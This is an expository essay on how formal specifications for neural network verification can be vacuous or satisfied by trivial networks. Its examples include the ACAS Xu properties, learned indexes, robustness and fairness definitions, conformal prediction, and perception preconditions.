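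A network with constant outputs can satisfy properties 1 to 4. For example, suppose a network always returns a score of 0 for weak left, 1 for clear of conflict and 2 for every other advisory. The score for clear of conflict is below 1,500 and is neither the highest nor the lowest, so all four properties hold. This network advises a weak left turn in every situation.

With property 6 included, no fixed set of scores can satisfy all the properties for the network to which it applies. Property 6 requires clear of conflict to have the lowest score when the intruder is far away, while properties 3 and 4 forbid this when the intruder is close ahead. Property 5 applies to the same network and requires strong right to have the lowest score in some situations, so fixed scores cannot satisfy both properties 5 and 6 unless two advisories may tie for the lowest score. Property 10 has the same effect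 as property 6 on a different network.

Each of the remaining 43 networks could be a constant function and still meet every property that applies to it. Always advising weak left is enough for 42 of them, including the networks for properties 7 and 8, and always advising strong left is enough for the network for property 9.

Even the two networks that can't be constants need only one of their five inputs, the distance to the intruder. They could both advise clear of conflict when the intruder is more than 5,000 feet away and strong right otherwise. This rule satisfies properties 3, 4 and 5, which cover distances of at most 1,800 feet, and properties 6 and 10, which start at 12,000 and 36,000 feet. A small network can implement it by making the score for clear of conflict fall steadily with distance, which also satisfies properties 1 and 2 if the unused advisories keep a high score. The ten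 properties therefore permit a collision-avoidance system in which no network uses the intruder's heading, its speed, or which side it is on.

Katz and colleagues chose the listed properties as realistic tests for their solver, not as a complete specification, and they left it to future work to verify that following the networks' advice avoids collisions. The lookup table that the networks compress is a much fuller reference. Property 8 was useful because the solver found an input for which the network disagreed with the table, confirming a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulations. The properties work well as spot checks on networks trained to imitate the table, but they are much weaker evidence about a network whose origin is unknown.

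How hard a property is to prove is also a poor guide to how strong it is. A constant network would obviously satisfy property 1, yet the solver took 394,517 seconds in total (about 110 hours) to prove that the property holds for 41 networks, and it timed out on the other four.

Property 2 has a different weakness. The solver found violations in 35 of the 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after a turn they may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away. The constant network that always advises weak left satisfies the property, while nearly all the trained networks violate it.

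### How people use the properties now

The ten properties are still a standard benchmark. In the 2026 competition, described by Ladner and colleagues, verifiers had to check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for a total of 186 instances with a time limit of 116 seconds each. Extending properties 2, 3 and 4 to every network does not change the count above, so 43 of the networks could still be constants. The benchmark still serves its purpose of comparing verifiers, because a good verifier should prove weak properties as reliably as strong ones, and property 2 remains a good test of whether a tool can find a violation.

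It matters more when people use the properties as a target. In *SpecRepair*, Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) retrained ACAS Xu networks that violated a property until a verifier could prove that they met it, and compared their method with three others. Of the 36 repair tasks, 33 were about property 2. Their tool succeeded 28 times and a competing tool, nRepair, 29 times, always on property 2. To see what else had changed, they compared each repaired network with its original on uniformly sampled inputs, because the training data are not public.

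The repaired networks met the same specification but behaved quite differently. At the median, those from SpecRepair gave the same advice as the original on 99.5% of the inputs, and their scores differed by 0.1 on average. Those from nRepair agreed with the original on 87.6%, and their scores differed by nearly 2,000. One network that SpecRepair successfully repaired agreed with its original on only 14.5% of the inputs, although its scores had barely changed, presumably because they were so close together that small shifts changed which was lowest. All these networks have a valid proof of property 2, but the proof doesn't show how closely each one matches its original.

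Bauer-Marquart and colleagues also tried a harder task, in which one network had to satisfy properties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 together. None of the tools managed it within the three-hour limit, although a network that always advises weak left satisfies all five. The task was hard because the tools searched for a network close to the original, a requirement that was not in the specification. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues rightly remark that a successful repair is worthless if it compromises accuracy. They therefore relied on measuring accuracy to rule out many of the useless networks that one might expect the specification to exclude.

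### Learned database indexes

For some components, the specification alone can do nearly all of that. A database keeps its records sorted by key, and an index finds a record's position from its key. The traditional index is a B-tree, a branching structure that narrows the search step by step. A learned index instead uses a model to predict the position, and the database then searches a few slots on either side.

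Wei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, specify such an index as follows. Let K[0], K[1] and so on be the sorted keys, let DB(K[i]) be the position of key K[i], and let ε be an error bound that the user chooses. Then

for every key from K[i] to K[i+1]: DB(K[i]) − ε ≤ f(key) ≤ DB(K[i+1]) + ε.

There is one such line for every pair of neighbouring keys, and together they cover keys that are missing from the database as well as those in it. The sorted order determines where a missing key would belong. Missing keys matter because someone may ask for all records between two values that are not themselves keys. Tan, Zhu and Guo (2021) point out in *Building Verified Neural Networks with Specifications for Systems* that earlier learned indexes checked prediction errors only for existing keys, so the prediction for a missing key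 could be arbitrarily wrong.

This specification passes the constant-function test. With n keys in positions 0 to n − 1, the first line allows no prediction above 1 + ε, and the last allows none below n − 2 − ε. A constant can satisfy both only if ε is at least (n − 3)/2, roughly half the size of the database. One of the databases that Wei and colleagues used had 145,000 keys, so a constant would need an error bound of about 72,500 slots. Nobody would choose such a bound, because each lookup could then require searching nearly the whole database.

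Tan and colleagues started with an error bound of 100 slots for 190,000 keys. A single prediction can meet that bound for at most 201 neighbouring keys, so any index that meets the specification must produce at least 946 different outputs. The car's speed band could be met with five. A component that meets the index specification can do little except the task.

Taken alone, each line of the specification constrains only the output for one gap between keys, and a constant satisfies it. The specification is strong because it has many lines whose output ranges lie far apart. When a specification is split into separate verification instances, a constant can likewise satisfy a single instance. Ladner and colleagues describe another competition benchmark, in which networks generate a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance and then estimate the distance from the picture. Each instance restricts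 the request to a small range and requires the estimate to fall in a slightly larger range around the same centre. A network that always returned that centre would pass the instance but fail others whose ranges do not overlap with it. LinearizeNN, the aircraft-taxiing benchmark, instead lets the permitted band move with the input inside a single instance. A constant fits such a band only if the linear function at its centre varies by no more than the width of the band.

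A strict specification is harder to train for. Tan and colleagues used a small network to choose among ten linear models, each of which predicted positions in its own part of the database. They gave each model an error bound of 100 slots and raised it by 50 whenever the model still failed verification after five rounds of retraining. Six models passed at once, three needed six rounds and one increase, and the last needed 13 rounds and two increases. The original specification was feasible, since the correct position was always in the admissible set, so the difficulty was in the models or the training. A straight line may be unable to follow thousands of randomly spaced keys that closely. Wei and colleagues later trained a single larger network for their 145,000 keys and had a verified index after four hours.

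Even this specification omits size and speed, which matter here. A B-tree meets it without error. A B-tree is not a trivial implementation, since it does find records, but using one defeats the purpose of training a network, which is to have a smaller and faster index. The omission does little harm because size and speed are easy to measure.

The larger limitation is that few tasks define their correct outputs as completely as sorting does. Tan and colleagues give the example of recommending films to a new user, where it is unclear which outputs to expect. Someone writing a specification user by user would not know what output to require for each one.

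## Robustness, fairness and abstention

Robustness, monotonicity and fairness requirements compare a component's outputs with each other, so they can be written without knowing which outputs are correct. For example, a film service can require that two users with the same viewing history see the same films. A component can meet all of these requirements by giving the same output for every input, and it can also meet some versions by declining to answer.

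### Five comparisons

In the table, f(x) is a network's list of scores for an input x, F(x) is the class with the highest score, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs. For monotonicity, f(x) is a single number. Whoever writes the specification chooses ε, δ and K.

| Property | Requirement | If f(x) = c for every x |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness at x₀ | F(x) = F(x₀) whenever ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε | Both sides are the same class |
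| Global robustness of the scores | ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ whenever ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε | 0 ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz continuity | ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ | 0 ≤ K‖x − x′‖ |
| Monotonicity in input i | f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and all other inputs are equal | c ≤ c |
| Individual fairness | F(x) = F(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in a sensitive attribute | Both sides are the same class |

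The last column proves that a constant function satisfies all five requirements. Choosing stricter numbers doesn't rule out constant functions. Lowering K, for example, excludes more of the networks that respond to their input, and at K = 0 only constant functions remain.

Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, call this version of individual fairness dependency fairness. It is a simple reading of the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. A more general reading uses a distance to measure how similar two people are and limits the difference between their outputs in proportion to that distance, which makes fairness a Lipschitz condition. A lender that refuses every applicant satisfies both readings. Boetius and Leue point out another trivial solution for dependency fairness, which is to withhold the sensitive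 attribute from the network. Any function of the remaining inputs then passes, even if one of them, such as a postcode, largely reveals the attribute.

### Two copies of one network

A verifier can check local robustness one run at a time. It runs the network on x₀, records the class, and looks for a nearby input with a different class. A counterexample to any of the other four properties needs more than one input. For example, it takes a pair of inputs to show that a network's scores change too fast. Multi-run properties like these are examples of hyperproperties, and ordinary network verifiers can't take them as input directly.

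Boetius and Leue verify properties that compare several runs of a network by building a larger network from three parts. The first part generates the inputs to compare. The second part runs a copy of the original network on each input, which is called self-composition. The third part computes a number from the inputs and outputs that is zero or more exactly when they satisfy the property. The verifier then only has to prove that this number is never negative, which is an ordinary property of a single run of the larger network.

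For monotonicity, the first part takes any two inputs and orders their values for feature i, smaller first. Standard network components can do this exactly, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). The third part subtracts one output from the other. For fairness, the larger network needs one copy of the original network for each value of the sensitive attribute.

The monotonicity formula printed in their paper requires an output not to increase when input i increases, but it mistakenly omits the condition that the other inputs stay the same. If two input vectors have the same value for input i, the formula applies to them in both orders, so their outputs must be equal. The network can therefore use only input i to compute this output. A credit score that should fall as debt rises, for example, could not use income at all. Requiring the other inputs to be equal corrects the formula.

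Boetius and Leue did not test their construction on real networks. They report that verifiers could not handle global robustness in 2017, but that specialised methods have since verified both global robustness and fairness.

### Tying comparisons to correct values

A specification that only requires a model's outputs to be similar across inputs is satisfied by a model that always gives the same output, because it doesn't fix what any output should be. Adding the correct outputs for a few reference inputs, or requiring some outputs to differ, can exclude such constant models.

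Labelled images can serve as reference points. The specification then requires F(x) to equal the image's correct label, rather than merely F(x₀), for every x within ε of a labelled image x₀. A constant function cannot satisfy this requirement if two of the images have different labels. For the lender, the reference points could be past applicants, including some who should have received a loan and some who should not have.

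The toy car shows what happens when the author requires a difference instead. Suppose quadrupling the distance must raise the speed by at least 6 m/s:

f(4d) ≥ f(d) + 6 for 10 ≤ d ≤ 22.5.

No constant speed c satisfies this, since c is never as large as c + 6. But a network can meet the requirement at every distance by setting 20 m/s up to 22.5 metres from the obstacle, increasing the speed steadily with distance to 26 m/s at 40 metres, and keeping it at 26 m/s beyond that. The car then can't stop in time from any distance below 67.6 metres. At ten metres, for example, it drives at 20 m/s and needs 40 metres to stop.

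Any requirement that constrains only differences between outputs has this weakness, because adding the same amount to every output leaves the differences unchanged. Similarly, swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout a classifier's outputs would leave it exactly as robust and fair as before.

One correct value can make the comparisons useful. Suppose the author requires a speed of at most 10 m/s at 10 metres, and a Lipschitz constant of 1/4, so that the speed changes by at most 0.25 m/s per metre. Together these give

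f(d) ≤ 10 + (d − 10)/4 = 7.5 + d/4.

This is the straight line that stayed within the speed band, so the car can always stop, although the author set a limit at only one distance. Adding the quadrupling rule excludes constants and forces the car to travel at 6 m/s or more from 40 metres on. All three requirements can be met together, for example by the line v = 7.5 + d/4.

### Refusing to answer

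Local robustness constrains a classifier only near one input. The obvious extension to every input requires F(x) = F(x′) whenever ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, which only a constant classifier can satisfy. Any two images are linked by a chain of images, each within ε of the next. The class can't change at any step, so the two images must have the same class.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson avoided this problem in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) by adding an extra class, ⊥, that lets the network reject inputs. They called a network globally robust if, for any two inputs at most ε apart, it gives both the same class or rejects at least one. A strip of rejected inputs then separates any two classes.

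Their construction starts with an ordinary classifier with scores y₁, y₂ and so on, and a Lipschitz bound Kᵢ for each score. If class j has the highest score, the score for ⊥ is

y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε over all other classes i.

Changing the input by at most ε can lower yⱼ by at most Kⱼε and raise yᵢ by at most Kᵢε. If yⱼ is above y⊥, no other class can overtake class j. Suppose the two highest scores are 5 and 3, and every Lipschitz bound is 1. With ε = 0.5, y⊥ is 4, which is below 5, so the network returns class j, but with ε = 1.5, y⊥ rises to 6 and the network rejects the input.

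The paper's first theorem is that if the extended network doesn't output ⊥, it gives the same class as the original classifier, and no change to the input of size ε or less can alter the original classifier's output. The second theorem is that a network built with ε/2 is globally robust for ε. If two inputs are accepted, meaning the network doesn't output ⊥ for either, and are at most ε apart, their midpoint is within ε/2 of both. The original classifier must therefore give the midpoint the same class as each input, so the two inputs have the same class.

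As Leino and colleagues acknowledge, a network that rejects everything also satisfies their definition. They discourage this in training by never using ⊥ as the correct label, so that every rejection counts as a mistake. They also report verified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and with a proof that no change up to ε would alter the class. A network that rejects everything scores 0%, but one that assigns every image the same class scores 10% for any ε on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs divided equally among ten classes.

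A robustness certificate is a proof that a network's prediction for a single input is stable. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the prediction can still be wrong, and that a confidently wrong network stays wrong throughout the certified region. Verified robust accuracy therefore has to count only certified predictions that are correct. Otherwise a network that gave the same answer for every input would score 100%. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports both quantities. One CIFAR-10 network had certificates for 46.1% of the test images but a verified robust accuracy of 36.0%, so about a tenth of the images had a certified wrong answer.

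Verified robust accuracy has risen considerably since 2021. Researchers often report it for ε = 36/255, a change as large as moving one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports recent results, shown here beside the older ones.

| Network and test set | ε | Correct on unaltered images | Verified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leino and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% |
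| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| Larger LipNeXt with generated training images, CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt trained for a larger ε, ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a constant network would score about 0.1%. All the networks in the table clearly use their input, though their guarantees cover only very small changes to an image.

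A larger ε favours networks that respond less to their input. At ε = 108/255 on CIFAR-10, AOL, an older design, has a verified robust accuracy of 49.0%, compared with 43.3% for the LipNeXt network in the table's second row. But AOL classifies only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 85.0% for LipNeXt. If ε is large enough, a constant network has a higher verified robust accuracy than either, at 10%. Readers can see this trade-off only if a paper reports accuracy on unaltered images alongside verified robust accuracy.

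Verified robust accuracy is an average over test images, so it can also hide a failure on an entire class. A network that rejected every truck could still reach 90% on CIFAR-10. The figure can also be wrong if the program that computes it has flaws. Brau and colleagues describe a formal verification project that exposed flaws in the reference code of Leino and colleagues. In one demonstration, the code certified a network on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, although attacks within the certified distance succeeded on a large share of them.

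### Low confidence as a way out

A network can also avoid a robustness requirement by having low confidence. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) exempts inputs near class boundaries without adding a reject class. It measures confidence as the gap between the highest score and the next highest, and requires the classification to stay the same under a perturbation only if the gap reaches a threshold. Its tool looks for the lowest threshold at which the network meets this requirement. For one network that classifies handwritten digits, the tool found the exact gap above which blacking out a small square in the middle of the image can never turn a 2 into a 3.

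They exclude constant classifiers by assuming that the classifier assigns every class to at least one input. This is a weak assumption, because a network could satisfy it with a few patches of noise. A network that isn't constant can also benefit from the exemption. Dividing all its scores by 1,000 leaves every classification unchanged and makes every gap 1,000 times smaller, so the network passes at a threshold 1,000 times lower. The division also reduces its Lipschitz constant and the change in its scores, which helps it meet two of the five comparisons without making it more robust.

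This manipulation does not change certified distances. For ordinary Euclidean distance, Brau and colleagues give the certified distance as the gap divided by the product of √2 and the Lipschitz constant. Dividing the scores by 1,000 shrinks the gap and the constant by the same factor, so the distance stays the same.

*Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) uses percentages instead of gaps. A standard formula, softmax, converts the scores into confidences that add up to 100% over all classes. The table gives four of the paper's robustness definitions. Its last column is for a network with nearly equal scores for all classes.

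| Definition | Requirement for every x within ε of x₀ | Network with nearly equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | The class is the same as at x₀, or the confidence at x is below τ | Passes, as its confidence is always low |
| Strong | If the confidence at x₀ is at least τ₁, the class at x is the same and its confidence is above τ₂ | Passes, as it never reaches τ₁ |
| Smooth | The confidence in the class of x₀ changes by less than τ | Passes, as its confidence barely changes |
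| Top-k | The k classes with the highest scores are the same as at x₀ | May fail, as small changes can reorder the classes |

Two examples from the paper show how these definitions differ. In the first, the network recognises a horse with 85.64% confidence, but after a small change to the input it classifies the horse as a deer with 24.13% confidence. Relaxed robustness with a threshold of 80% tolerates this error. In the second, the network still recognises a ship, but its confidence falls from 96.17% to 22.21%, which violates strong robustness.

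A constant network satisfies all four definitions. With ten classes, dividing a network's scores by a large enough number also makes it pass the first three, because this brings every confidence close to 10% without changing any classification. This works even for a network that the smallest input change can fool. The paper's 8,870 benchmarks use existing competition networks that nobody had adjusted to these definitions, so this does not discredit its experiments. But someone who adopts one of the definitions as a target should also require correct answers with high confidence at labelled images. Every network satisfies top-k robustness if k is the number of classes.

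### Sets of answers

Conformal prediction lets a classifier express doubt by returning a set of labels instead of one. The user sets aside labelled examples and measures how poorly the classifier's scores fit each correct label. For a new input, the method returns every label whose misfit is within the level that about 90% of the correct labels stayed under. If the new input comes from the same source as the examples, the set C(X) contains the correct label Y with the promised probability:

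P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is 0.1 for a promise of 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves this guarantee, known as marginal coverage, and emphasises that it holds only on average over the data. It holds however poor the classifier is.

A method that ignores both the input and the classifier can provide the same guarantee by returning every label 90% of the time and no label otherwise. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a similar predictor as a baseline for numerical forecasts and calls its predictions practically useless. That predictor meets its target exactly by alternating between infinite and empty ranges in a fixed cycle. Standard conformal prediction can also be uninformative. With a 90% guarantee and fewer than nine examples, it returns every label for every input, because there are too few examples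 to set a threshold.

Set size reveals the problem, because with 1,000 classes the useless method returns 900 labels on average. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) argues that evaluations should compare average set size and need not report coverage, since a correct implementation can miss its coverage target only by chance. However, a limit on size must be paired with a coverage requirement, because a method that always returns the empty set would satisfy any limit. Even with both, a small average can be misleading. A classifier that is right 95% of the time could reach 90% coverage by returning its best label for about 95% of inputs, chosen at random, and nothing for the rest. The average size would then be below one because some users received no answer.

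Marginal coverage also allows the errors to fall on the same people. If one group makes up 10% of patients, a diagnostic system could be wrong for everyone in that group, right for everyone else, and still reach 90% coverage. Conditional coverage prohibits this by requiring 90% for each input. It still allows the useless method, because if a random draw decides when to return every label, each patient has the same 90% chance of getting a set that contains the right diagnosis.

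Requiring conditional coverage can even make the useless random draw the best available method. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) considers methods that guarantee conditional coverage for any data distribution. If the range of possible outputs is finite, the expected size of such a method's set is at least 1 − α times the whole range at any input that has zero probability of occurring exactly, as is typically true of continuous measurements. With a guarantee of 90%, the sets must therefore cover at least 90% of the range on average, which is no better than the random draw.

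In practice, people settle for something between marginal and conditional coverage. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) describes methods that approximate conditional coverage over regions of the input space, or balance coverage across classes. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers measures of how far a method with marginal coverage falls short of conditional coverage. A hospital could, for example, require 90% coverage within each age group and an average of at most three diagnoses per patient. The right calibration can secure the coverage, but the hospital would have to measure whether an average of three diagnoses is enough to achieve it, because that depends on the classifier.

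## Specifying perception when the concept has no formula

An engineer might require a car's camera network to report a pedestrian whenever the image shows one. On its own, this rule permits a network that reports a pedestrian in every image. Adding a second rule, that the network must report no pedestrian when the image shows none, rules out any network that gives the same report for every image. Together, the two rules determine the correct report for each image. Their postconditions are easy to write formally, but their preconditions are not, because nobody has a formula over pixel values for "shows a pedestrian".

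No formula defines a concept such as "pedestrian", so researchers have tried several substitutes. A verifier can process all of them, but a proof that uses one can succeed for reasons that have little to do with pedestrians.

### From metres to pixels

Even networks that don't process images face a milder form of the problem, the embedding gap between quantities such as metres and a network's rescaled numbers, which the Vehicle language addresses. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle* (2025), describe a learned component as three functions in a row. An embedding function e turns meaningful quantities into the network's inputs, the network f computes its outputs, and a function u turns those back into meaningful quantities. A proof that the whole system is safe then takes three steps:

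1. Any component with property Φ, stated in metres, makes the system safe.
2. Any network with property Ξ, stated in the network's own numbers, has property Φ once e and u are added.
3. The trained network f has property Ξ.

Proof assistants handle step 1 well and network verifiers handle step 3, but neither suits step 2.

Their example is a car on a road 6 metres wide in a gusty cross-wind. Its network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's position, p and q, in metres from the centre of the road, and returns a change in sideways velocity. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, Φ requires

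−1.25 < f(p, q) + 2p − q < 1.25.

The embedding function maps positions from −4 to 4 metres onto the range from 0 to 1, so p = 8x₀ − 4 and q = 8x₁ − 4. Substituting these gives Ξ, where y is the network's output:

2.75 < 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y < 5.25, for x₀ and x₁ from 0.09375 to 0.90625.

Vehicle derives the second formula from the first automatically. A road engineer can check the first but would understand little of the second. The specification also rules out constant functions, because the output must lie between −11 and −8.5 when the readings are p = 3.25 and q = −3.25, and between 8.5 and 11 when they are swapped.

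Step 2 works here because e is a formula. For a camera, e would have to turn a street with a pedestrian 20 metres away into pixels, for any weather and any pedestrian, so Daggitt and colleagues say that their method does not easily apply to computer vision. Alternative methods for vision either approximate the set of relevant images or replace the camera with a function that a verifier can analyse.

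### Small regions around labelled images

The most common substitute replaces "x shows a 7" with "x is within distance ε of a training image labelled 7". Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) call this approach "data as specification" in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*. They examined how much of MNIST it covers, using the 10,000 test images in this standard collection of handwritten digits. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference at any single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

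For one test image of a 1, the closest training image was 0.5294 away, but changing that training image by 0.2 was enough to make the network output 8. Any region around the training image in which the network is always right must therefore be too small to reach the test image, and a better verifier would not change this. The largest ε in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, less than the distance between any two images of the same digit. The regions around the training images reportedly contain 0% of the test images.

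A nearly useless network can meet this specification. Suppose a network gives the right label within 0.05 of every training image and outputs 1 everywhere else, which is possible if training images with different labels are more than 0.1 apart. It outputs 1 for every test image, so it is right about only the 1,135 that show a 1. The specification passes the constant-function test but still permits this network. Real networks do better because of how people train them, not because of the specification.

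### Patterns of neuron activity

Geng and colleagues proposed defining a class by how its images activate neurons inside the network. They treat a neuron as active if its output is positive and as inactive otherwise. An activation pattern requires some neurons to be active and others to be inactive, and leaves the rest free.

To mine a pattern for the digit 7, they ran every training image labelled 7 through the network and counted how often each neuron was active. With a threshold δ of 0.99, any neuron that was active for at least 99% of these images goes on the active list, and any neuron that was active for at most 1% goes on the inactive list. The specification is then

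for all x: if x follows the pattern for 7, then F(x) = 7.

Here x can be any image, however far from the training data. Ordinary verifiers can check the formula, and fixing the state of some neurons makes the check easier.

Lowering δ puts more neurons on the lists, so fewer images follow the pattern. The table shows the paper's counts summed over the ten digits.

| Threshold δ | Test images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
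|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 |

At δ = 1.00 the patterns cover nearly every test image, but they are too loose to prove much. The verifier found images that follow the pattern for 1 but that the network labels as something else, and for any two digits it could construct an image that follows both patterns. At δ = 0.99 it proved that no image can follow two patterns, and that the network outputs 1 for every image that follows the pattern for 1. That pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. This figure applies only to the digit 1, whose images vary less than those of other digits, although the paper's abstract gives it as a figure for MNIST.

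At δ = 0.90, only 24 of the 892 test images of a 5 follow the pattern for 5. With enough neurons on the lists, a pattern could require a combination of states that no image produces. A verifier would then prove the specification simply because no image meets its condition, just as no distance satisfies 90 ≤ d ≤ 10. Counting how many unseen images follow the pattern reveals this vacuity and takes almost no computation.

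The method worked less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10 no pattern existed at δ = 1.00, so Geng and colleagues used lower thresholds and combined the patterns with regions around reference images. At δ = 0.90 they verified 3 of 7 images for ε = 0.12, ten times the competition's value, checking each image against only one wrong class. Each proof covers only the images within ε of the reference image that also follow the pattern. If no image did, the proof would be empty, so a reader needs to know at least whether the reference image follows the pattern.

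A pattern can also reproduce the network's mistakes. Suppose every training photograph of a horse carries the same photographer's watermark, and the network has learned to recognise the watermark. The mined pattern will then describe the watermark, and the verifier may well prove that the network outputs "horse" whenever the watermark is present. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that matches their pattern for 1, and they conclude that the label is wrong because the digit also looks like a 1 to people. (Their counts list no such image for the pattern they verified, so the example may come from another setting.) The pattern comes from the network under test, so somebody has to look at the image to decide whether the label or the network is wrong.

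Software engineers face the same risk when they let a language model write specifications for existing code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gives a model a requirement in plain English and a C program that may be wrong. A wrong program should fail verification against a faithful specification. If it passes, the specification may be too weak, or the model may have copied the program's error into it. The written requirement provides an independent standard for code, but only the labels provide one for images of horses.

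In a follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) widen the patterns. They start from a full pattern and free one neuron at a time, keeping the change if the verifier can still prove the property. The resulting patterns constrain far fewer neurons and cover much larger regions, which reduces the risk that few images follow them. But the procedure widens the precondition as far as the proof allows, so it fits the specification even more closely to what the network already does. It also needs many runs of the verifier. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, the team could only estimate the patterns, not verify them.

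### A second network as the precondition

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use a second network, g, to decide whether the precondition holds. They call it a specification network. If g detects stop signs and f controls the car, the requirement becomes

for all x: if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

A verifier can check this by analysing both networks together. If the proof succeeds, f brakes for every sign that g detects, so f can miss a sign only if g misses it too. The proof therefore does not rule out errors the two networks share. If both overlook signs partly covered by snow, g outputs "no", the specification requires nothing of f, and the car drives past the sign even though the proof is valid. If g is a copy of f's own sign detector, the proof shows only that f brakes for the signs it detects itself. Xie and colleagues advise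 training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture.

Anyone can count the signs that f misses on a set of labelled photographs without g or a proof. The advantage of the proof is that g can be reused. A regulator could spend years testing one stop-sign detector, and each manufacturer could then prove that its own network brakes whenever that detector outputs "yes", including for photographs nobody has taken. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV might supply specification networks. The rule would still need a converse, since a car that always brakes satisfies it.

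Their experiments used small networks, with one to three hidden layers, on MNIST and on German traffic signs shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. They tested three properties in 2,200 verification tasks, five times each with different networks. The first property was that if g detects class c, f outputs c. On MNIST, their tool found counterexamples to every property, apart from one timeout. On the traffic signs, it proved the first property for all the networks but found counterexamples to the other two.

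Xie and colleagues attribute these proofs to the low resolution of the images. But the proofs cover every possible 16-by-16 image, including random noise, and one would expect two separately trained networks to disagree on at least one of these, as they did on the digits. A detector that never outputs "yes" would produce the same result, and it could look accurate because it would be right about every image that does not show its class. The paper reports no check for this. One further query per detector would determine whether any x makes g(x) = yes, and running the detectors on labelled signs would show whether they work. This doubt does not arise for the digits, because a counterexample to the first property is an image for which g outputs "yes".

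A specification network can also exclude meaningless images. Xie and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, to approximate the set of images a network will receive in use. They then apply the specification only to images that the autoencoder reconstructs to within ε. For one property on MNIST, the counterexamples found without this filter were mostly noise and none looked like a digit, while those found with it were recognisable. But if ε is too small, no image passes the filter and the specification holds vacuously.

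Recent work replaces purpose-built detectors with large pretrained models. *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) maps the internal values of a vision network onto those of CLIP, a model trained on a very large set of captioned images. When the network classifies something as a truck, an engineer can check whether concepts such as "metallic" and "rectangular" are also present. Engineers don't have to label images for every concept, and the check can help them locate a fault. However, the paper uses this method to test, debug and monitor a network, and the results are only as good as how well CLIP represents the concepts.

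Other work leaves perception out of the guarantee. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) concerns models that write reports on medical images. Each report has a findings section, which describes the image, and an impression section, which gives the diagnosis. The method translates the findings into logic and checks whether the diagnosis follows from them under rules that clinicians have audited. The check doesn't use the image, so a model that wrote the same consistent report for every patient would pass.

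### A precondition read from the network's own layers

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues worked with a network from Audi that takes camera images and returns the next point for the car to steer towards. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. To define "bends to the right", they trained a small classifier, called an input property characteriser, on images that people had labelled. The classifier's inputs are the values of neurons close to the network's output, not pixels.

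This makes the proof much smaller. The verifier can ignore the earlier layers and check whether any values of those late neurons make the characteriser output "yes" while the rest of the network produces the forbidden steering. If it allows arbitrary values, it finds counterexamples that no real image would cause. Cheng and colleagues therefore allowed only values within the ranges seen on the training data, which came from one segment of a German motorway, and sometimes also limited the differences between neighbouring neurons. A monitor in the car raises a warning whenever a neuron's value falls outside its range (for example, −0.1 to 0.6), because the proof no longer applies. Narrower ranges make the proof easier but the warnings more frequent, so the rate of warnings shows how much of the car's driving the proof covers.

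They proved the property about steering far left, but could not prove that the network never suggests going straight when the road bends right. They suspect that a limitation of the network itself is the reason. The proof assumes that the characteriser is right about every image. To relax this assumption, they define γ as the probability that an image shows a right bend but the characteriser outputs "no", and claim a guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network is safe on all the training images.

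That figure can be high even when the proof is vacuous. If 5% of images show a right bend, a characteriser that always outputs "no" has γ = 5%. The guarantee is then 95%, although the proof covers no right bends. Dividing γ by the share of images that show a right bend corrects this, because it gives the share of right bends that the characteriser misses, which here is 100%.

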